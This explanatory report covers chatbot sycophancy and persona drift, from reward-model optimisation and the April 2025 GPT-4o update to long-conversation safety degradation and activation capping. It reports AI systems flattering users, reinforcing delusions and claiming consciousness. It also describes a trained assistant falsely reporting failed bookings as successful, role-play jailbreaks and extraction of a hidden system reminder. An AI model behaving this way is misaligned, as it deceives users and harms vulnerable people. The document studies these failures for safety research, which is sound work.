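The approval score often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies people prefer. In the widely used Bradley–Terry method, it gives each reply a score such that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose the flattering reply over the honest one 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices scores it about 0.4 higher. Optimisation can turn this mild preference into consistent flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a simpler procedure in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the best. Suppose one reply in ten is flattering and the reward model always ranks it above the honest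 ones. With 16 replies, the chance that at least one is flattering is 1 − 0.9^16, so users would get flattery about 81% of the time, even though raters preferred the honest reply 40% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This kind of training went wrong at OpenAI when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new signal was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

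Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The wedding example shows how this can happen. If policy has a weight of 8 and approval a weight of 2, approval has 20% of the total. Adding a signal of weight 1 that favours the same replies as approval raises their combined share to 3/11, or 27%, and the honest reply still scores higher. A second such signal would be just as harmless alone, but adding both raises the share to 4/12, or 33%, and the flattering reply scores higher. These weights are invented, but they show why testing changes separately doesn't establish that the combination is safe.

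The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had run its usual checks before release, and most of them revealed no problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

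OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But A/B test results are based partly on thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and this model had been rewarded in training for getting thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering.

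OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them warned that this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight for hands-on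 testing, and an early trial for users who opt in to give feedback.

Most of these changes address the failure directly. Long-term satisfaction is a less convincing remedy because it is still a form of approval, and Anthropic's disempowerment study found that people can approve of conversations that mislead them.

### Why approval is a poor target

An experiment the year before the GPT-4o update produced a worse version of the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had been through safety training and behaved well, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within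 a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

Real users wouldn't all reward unsound advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from background details, and it encouraged only them while treating everyone else properly. Giving each group the replies it liked earned the highest possible score. The model still did this when the background details no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

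The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as before on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests missed the change. Mixing safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than having no effect. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, with one exception. In a second setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter in place, the assistant stopped making this claim and instead talked users out of booking.

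Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose situations where they expected trouble, so their experiment doesn't show how often commercial training produces such behaviour. Commercial developers also combine approval with other signals. The mechanism is still a serious concern because it applies to user feedback in particular. A model has a lot of information about a user who has just described his life to it, and usually none about the paid annotator who will grade it, so with user feedback it can learn to treat different users differently.

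*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them. The researchers considered users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied mostly on the preferences of trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

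Even this more careful reward eventually failed. Version 12 won more than 70% of comparisons scored by a reward model, but real engagement fell. It had also begun to use far more emojis, which Meta reduced in later versions. Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public did increase engagement, by up to 19.4% on the measure of depth. For emotional bounds, this success is ambiguous, because engagement can rise either when a chatbot becomes better company or when users find it harder to leave.

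### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Training a model to sound kind may make it too agreeable, even without a thumbs-up signal. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned each model on the result. Then they asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

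Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees with him, while the original model corrects him.

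Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth was responsible. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that simply instructing two models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

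In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause and argue that the original experiment needed another control, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone. They ran that comparison on three models with about eight billion parameters each, using 15,870 conversations. Training on the unaltered conversations harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They attribute the losses to the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses disappeared, even with warm replies throughout.

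This correction is useful, but it doesn't rule out warmth as a cause. If the mismatch were the whole explanation, the cold models should have got worse too, because they were trained on the same conversations. Model size may explain some of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold training only on larger models, and their only model that lost general knowledge after warmth training was the smallest, a Llama of the size Shi and colleagues used. Small models may get worse after almost any fine-tuning, which would hide the specific effect of warmth.

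Shi and colleagues also found that, even with the well-matched training examples, making every reply warm lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Model | Honesty score before training | After training on warm replies throughout | After training on a tone suited to each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
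| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

In the last column, the training replies were warm for emotional support, direct for mathematics and firm where the user was pressing for agreement. This did better than uniform warmth on all three models, so much of the harm probably comes from being warm where the situation calls for something else. But sycophancy remained common on a test that makes the model choose between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, where Llama avoided the sycophantic answer 3.7% of the time before training and 9.6% afterwards. Neither team tested a model released in 2026, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

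In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies at five levels of flattery. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but warmth did not keep rising at the most flattering levels. A developer could therefore cut a lot of flattery without making the chatbot seem cold. The exception was conflict in personal relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. Flattery can also do damage in these conflicts, as in the wedding case.

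A developer that grades replies with one overall score can miss all this. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, describes a loop in which preference training rewards warm replies that lack substance, and single-score evaluation then rates the resulting model highly.

### What retraining achieved

Training can also reduce these failures, and OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best-documented case. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the models' replies or rated their safety. OpenAI then reported three kinds of result, which are easy to confuse because they don't all compare the new model with the same predecessor.

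| Type of conversation | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Automated test score, August to October | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

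The automated scores show a larger improvement than the clinicians' judgements do. For emotional reliance, the automated scores show failures falling from 50% of replies to 3%, a drop of 94%, while the clinicians' judgements show a drop of 42%. Part of this gap may be due to the different baselines, which were the August GPT-5 for the automated scores and GPT-4o for the clinicians. If the August GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had, some of the October improvement only reversed that decline. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report results for all three models on the same test, so we can't tell whether this happened.

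Disagreement among clinicians would also shrink the measured effect. In the simple model above, each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. If bad replies truly fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, these clinicians would reject 50% of all replies before the update and about 17% after it, because they would still reject 15% of the good ones. They would report a drop of 66%. Random error at this rate could therefore explain only part of the gap between 94% and 42%.

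The model may also have learned OpenAI's standard better than it learned good practice. The same taxonomies guide both training and grading, so the automated test partly measures how well the model learned them. Clinicians apply their own judgement, so their figures are probably a better guide to how much difference a professional would notice. The reduction they found, 39% to 52%, is still substantial. Estimates from real use are higher, at 65% to about 80%, but they may also reflect other safeguards that OpenAI introduced in the same period.

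Researchers outside OpenAI have also found improvement, along with a drawback. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 difficult conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as panic attacks, grief and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a language model scored each of the 2,100 replies out of ten.

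| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models differed much more at critical moments than on average. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's percentages don't show this kind of trade-off, because a single compliance figure can improve while a particular kind of mistake becomes more common.

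Keeman and Keeman had no connection with OpenAI, but the scoring tool belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded. They had not yet checked its scores against those of human experts. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so a user never reacted to a bad reply. The large differences in the self-harm conversation are more persuasive than the small differences in the averages.

### Users who wanted the old model back

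Many users did not consider the newer models an improvement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, people who had become attached to the older model complained that the new one was cold, and OpenAI made its tone warmer, as The Decoder reported. The company also temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. When it announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, some describing GPT-4o as the only one that really listened.

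Keeman and Keeman conclude that these users were mistaken about what had changed, because the three models' empathy scores were almost identical. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its occasional striking insights but didn't notice its failures. This is a guess, as they didn't interview any users. Their figures only partly fit it, because o4-mini's empathy varied more than GPT-4o's, yet nobody campaigned to save o4-mini. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

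The study's conclusion also goes further than its test allows. Each model received the same short instructions and talked with a scripted user with whom it had no history. The people who protested had talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many of them for months, and the model that first replaced it there was the full GPT-5, which the study didn't include. The automated judge gave every model nearly nine out of ten for empathy, so it could easily have missed a difference in humour or intimacy that mattered a great deal to these people.

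The protests put OpenAI in a difficult position. Some people had lost something they valued, and a sudden change in a companion's manner can hurt, as the closure of Soulmate showed. Users who find ChatGPT cold may also move to an app with looser bounds. But complaints are also an approval signal, one that affects the company's decisions instead of the model's training. A developer that made each new version warmer until the complaints stopped could end up with a model about as sycophantic as GPT-4o became through training on thumbs-up ratings, though more slowly. Only testing can show whether making GPT-5 warmer also made it less accurate, and the experiments on warmth give good reason to measure errors before and after any such change.

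### Rare cases, new situations and new versions

Retraining makes bad replies less likely, but it is hard to show that they have become rare enough. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations about suicide without a failure (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on that test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 5,400 poor responses a week among 1.8 million people. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and even then the result would hold only for conversations like those in the test.

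Real conversations keep changing, and a reward model can go out of date within weeks. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model at Meta, trained on data up to late September 2024, on live chats from the following three months. It correctly predicted which replies annotators would prefer 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Retraining with new data from each period raised accuracy on that period's chats to between 63% and 67%. A developer that relies on such a model has to keep paying people for new judgements.

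Training can also make a model behave oddly when familiar elements appear in a new combination. Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks, such as expressions of desperation, to ordinary test questions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six models they tried. The original Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, and sometimes referred the user to crisis services without answering the question. Referring a desperate person to a crisis line is often right, but here the model applied that training to people who needed a medical answer.

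The same uncertainty returns with every new version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the models it introduced in August 2026, includes a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. Each score is the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
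| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

These are high scores for deliberately difficult conversations, and the August models handled self-harm better than the versions from before June. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of the large gain OpenAI made in June, a decline the company called statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

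The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when favourable results from users also outweighed a warning. An important difference is that the 2026 trials measured bad replies as well as user satisfaction. But bad replies about self-harm are so rare in ordinary use that a short trial could miss a moderate increase. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block releases based on indirect evidence even when A/B tests looked good, and it might have done so here.

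OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. Astra improved significantly in conversations where no single message reveals that the user may be at risk, and it was better at avoiding emotional reliance in under-18s. But GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, declined sharply on that last measure. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same company and generation.

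## Holding behaviour steady through long conversations

A chatbot that behaves well in training and at the start of a conversation can still drift as the conversation goes on. Its training and system prompt usually stay fixed during that time, but the text it replies to grows with every message.

### Why a model drifts

Language models pick up patterns from whatever text they receive, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets a chatbot keep to a style the user likes or continue a story, but it also perpetuates mistakes. Suppose a woman writes that her neighbour's porch light is flashing messages to her, and the chatbot calls this an interesting possibility. The model is then continuing a conversation in which the assistant has taken the messages seriously, so it will most likely take them seriously again.

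A short test can miss a tendency for each concession to make the next more likely. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of going along with a false belief in any reply, and each time it does so, the chance rises by five percentage points. Over 20 replies, it would go along with the belief 0.7 times on average, compared with 0.4 times if the chance stayed at 2%. Few tests would detect that difference. Over 50 replies, the averages would be about four and one.

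The model's instructions also seem to lose influence. In a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a Llama 2 model departed significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation. Li's team suggested that the model gives the system prompt less and less weight as the conversation grows.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversation length affects models' replies, using real transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. Each model received part of a conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and an automated judge graded its next reply. The researchers then added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Among replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage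 self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history also contains more bad replies to imitate, so Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already given the same kind of reply. With each additional 100 messages, the rate of delusional replies still rose by about four percentage points, and the rate of replies that cultivated a relationship with the user rose by about six. Replies that discouraged harm became about four points less common, while sycophancy did not change detectably. Earlier bad replies therefore explain only part of the drift, and removing them from the history would probably not eliminate it.

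### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example of how its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The training is unchanged, but it has less influence on the reply. Microsoft saw something similar in 2023, when it temporarily limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot.

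OpenAI's October 2025 figure of over 95% reliability came from a test 40 turns long, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues). The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations got longer, while the October version was steadier. This suggests that the 95% is the share of desirable replies at a given point, not the share of whole conversations without a failure. If 5% of replies failed independently, only about 13% of 40-reply conversations would have no failures (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share may be much higher, but it is still likely to be below 95%.

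A model can also refuse requests for self-harm instructions, the only kind in this test, and still become steadily more possessive or more credulous.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported further progress on long conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request, as with the man who wanted a note about his dog. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Taken literally, a 50% improvement means the starting rate was at most two-thirds, so the 95% from October can't describe how well the models handled these harder cases. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry signs of risk over into later conversations.

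### Whether drift is inevitable

Some models become safer as a conversation gets longer. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared five models using one long conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot adopted the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee collect evidence for his theory.

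The researchers then sent each model a set of worrying messages from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication. The models received these messages with no history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
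|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's behaviour drifted, with its average risk score rising from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. Without the history, it denied having emotions or consciousness, but with the full history it answered, "I am an emergent mind". Grok scored 1.65 with no history, so its problem was poor behaviour from the start rather than drift.

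Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 treated the same history as evidence that Lee was unwell. They often took responsibility for what Anima had said, so that Lee would be less likely to feel betrayed when they changed course. Their results are good evidence that not every model has to get worse as a conversation goes on.

These results are weaker evidence of how these models behave in practice. Nicholls and colleagues tested one invented conversation and usually generated a single reply to each message. GPT-5 had also written Anima's replies. Claude might never have written those replies, so the experiment shows it could recover from such a history, but not how often it would produce one.

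In the real transcripts that Moore and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 did get worse with more history, even though it is a later model than GPT-5.2. Lee's decline may have been easier to recognise because the researchers planned his story to escalate towards delusion, whereas real conversations are less directed. GPT-5.4 was still much better than older models, showing delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, against 50.3% for GPT-4o.

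These figures may be too favourable, because both teams queried the models directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people use. In the original transcripts, most of them from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies were delusional. Moore and colleagues selected harmful passages, so they expected a lower rate when they ran GPT-4o again. But they also suspect that ChatGPT's system prompt and memory contributed to the original behaviour, and their test included neither.

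### Changing the system prompt

The quickest way to change a deployed chatbot is to rewrite its system prompt, because a new prompt needs no training and reaches every user at once. OpenAI did this overnight in April 2025 to limit GPT-4o's flattery, whereas restoring the earlier model took about a day.

A bad instruction spreads just as fast. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Nicholls and colleagues connect the episode to xAI's permissive approach to content. In its public apology, xAI blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok was told not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Matching someone's tone is often polite, but here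 it led Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies. An instruction to mirror a distressed or grandiose user carries the same kind of risk.

Instructions about manner also tend to lose their effect as a conversation goes on. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which prompts made three models sarcastic or cold. Over 100 turns, the models moved back towards their usual style, and the cold ones used increasingly empathic language. A system prompt meant to make an overly warm model more reserved may therefore work best early in a conversation, when users need it least.

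### Inserting reminders

Developers can counter this fading by repeating the instructions during the conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. They told four models to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) chatting with a friend. Four models acting as judges rated the student's symptoms after every four messages, and the researchers counted changes in those ratings as drift.

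| What the researchers inserted | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| The full description of the student | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviour that had changed | 87% |

Reminders sent only after the ratings had changed worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule. Monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct than when to do so. In the most successful version, another model read the latest messages, compared the student's symptoms with those at the start, and wrote a few sentences of specific advice, such as to show more distraction.

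The 87% probably overstates how well the method would work in other uses. The model that wrote the advice could see the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the researchers used the same kind of ratings to measure success. The experiment also tested an assigned character, not the assistant character that post-training creates. To copy the method, a developer would need equally precise measurements of flattery or possessiveness and would have to pay for the monitoring.

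Two smaller studies address delusions more directly. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Regular reminders to stay grounded lowered the chatbot's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction did about as well, but 12 turns may be too few for its influence to fade. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's language had become.

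In its published system prompts from 2025, Anthropic explains that Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation, so Anthropic may add reminders to the end of a user's message. That summer, users got Claude to reveal the text of one. It contained instructions to avoid flattery and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality. Some users complained online that Claude had become cold and had begun questioning their mental health during ordinary work or fiction writing.

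Complaints of this kind can't show how common the problem was, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose one in 100 people in long conversations shows signs of psychosis, which is far above OpenAI's estimate for all weekly users. A reminder triggered by length alone would reach 99 people without such signs for every person with them. If it led the model to express unfounded concern to just 2% of those 99, it would trouble about two people without signs of psychosis for every person who had them.

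Chatbots also have difficulty judging when to express concern to someone who really is becoming ill. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless man whose odd experiences gradually turn into psychotic ideas. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated his messages as a possible clinical problem. GPT-5.1 Instant eventually treated them as one consistently, but never suggested he take a break from the chatbot.

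Claude Haiku 4.5 erred in the other direction, according to the researchers. By day 3 it was interpreting the messages clinically, and on 28 of the 30 days it told him to limit or end his use of chatbots, while offering little comfort. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar advice on 23 days but was much more supportive. Each model had only one conversation, and the raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was. The study also had no script for a healthy user, such as a tired man who is merely curious about surveillance, so it can't show how often Haiku would have responded to one with the same concern.

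### Locating the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the model's internal calculations, whereas prompts and reminders change what the model reads. Each layer of a language model represents every token, or piece of text, as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

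Lu and colleagues studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found the direction they were looking for as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. Another model wrote five prompts to elicit each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
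2. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model identified the replies that really expressed the role.
3. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations across those replies. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model answered as its normal self.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles that the model had fully adopted from the average for the normal assistant. The result is a direction that points from role-play towards the assistant, which they called the Assistant Axis.

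Any two sets of replies would yield some direction, so the researchers checked whether the Assistant Axis was important within the models. They separately calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which end was the assistant. In all three models, this direction was closely aligned with the Assistant Axis. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bard, ghost and trickster were nearer the other.

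They also changed the activations directly. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name or birthplace, and pushing Llama or Gemma further produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore affects the models' behaviour and does not just describe it.

### Which conversations cause drift

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

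Some kinds of message were particularly likely to shift the models' behaviour. One simulated user described her hands shaking at a pottery class. Others insisted that the model was hiding its true nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit had the opposite effect.

The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. In these conversations, drift was therefore more a response to what the user was now saying than a process that sped up on its own, and a practical question could bring the model back.

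This seems to conflict with Moore and colleagues' finding that a longer history changes the reply to the same message. But Moore and colleagues measured what the models wrote, while Lu and colleagues measured a single internal quantity over much shorter conversations. A user's messages also depend on what the chatbot has said. If a chatbot has spent an hour encouraging a man to believe that it is conscious, he is unlikely to ask next for something practical, such as a checklist.

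Distance from the assistant made harmful replies more likely but didn't guarantee them. The researchers asked Qwen to play various roles, then made a harmful request. Qwen rarely complied when it was near the assistant end. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but Qwen complied more often as the demon.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to stop models from moving too far. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for how much of the assistant direction an activation must contain. If h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, and t is the minimum, then:

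new activation = h + max(0, t − h·v) × v

The projection, h·v, measures how far the activation extends in the assistant direction. With t = 2, an activation with a projection of 1.2 receives an extra 0.8 in that direction to bring its projection up to 2, while one with a projection of 2.5 stays the same. The parts of the activation unrelated to that direction don't change, so the model can continue to discuss the user's divorce while its manner moves back towards the assistant's.

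The researchers applied this to every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tried different layers and minimums to find settings that reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role-play to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

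These are impressive results for such a small change, but a 60% reduction would still let roughly a quarter to a third of the role-play prompts succeed, since they had worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models without capping. The researchers also chose the settings using the same tests they reported results on, so performance on new prompts might be worse.

The evidence on emotional bounds comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that he was awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that his family was worried, and Qwen called him "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In others, Qwen promised a withdrawn user that it would be with her forever, and Llama encouraged someone who spoke of leaving the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models expressed doubt about the theory, suggested contact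 with other people and, in Llama's case, recognised signs of serious distress. We can't tell from a handful of conversations how often capping would work, and real users would have responded differently to the improved replies.

Capping suits large deployments in that it adds very little computation. For Llama, it would need about 260,000 extra multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the whole model. The added computation per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer, because no separate model has to reread it. Each new model would need its own axis, which means generating and grading about 330,000 replies, but a developer can automate that work.

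### The limits of a single direction

Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two medium-sized models, without using either model's extended reasoning. Larger commercial models may represent their character in a more complicated way. The researchers acknowledge that a single direction probably can't capture everything about the assistant, and that part of its character may not appear in the activations at all.

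The best minimum was also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so many replies that had not drifted would have fallen below it and changed slightly. Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched, and the test scores support this for the abilities measured. None of the four tests covered fiction, although requests for a distinctive voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant.

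A more basic limitation is that capping only addresses drift. It holds the assistant to its normal character, including any faults that came from training. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, flattered people from the first message because training had made flattery part of its normal character, and capping would presumably have preserved that.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are better suited to that problem. According to Lu and colleagues, these are also directions in a model's activations, but each represents a particular trait, such as sycophancy. A developer can use one to monitor or reduce the trait, or to check whether further training has strengthened it. Chen and colleagues also proposed steering a model during training to prevent unwanted traits from developing. However, developers have to choose the traits in advance. A sycophancy vector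 might detect flattery that the Assistant Axis misses, but it might not detect a chatbot discouraging someone from seeing friends.

Companion apps pose a different difficulty, because users come to them for a character other than the standard assistant. Making a devoted companion act more like a consultant might make it safer, but it would also change the character users chose. Safety and character may be partly separable. In one test, capped Qwen still played an unscrupulous character but steered the user towards legal alternatives. A company could also try to stabilise its own character instead of the assistant, but this would preserve any jealousy designed into that character.

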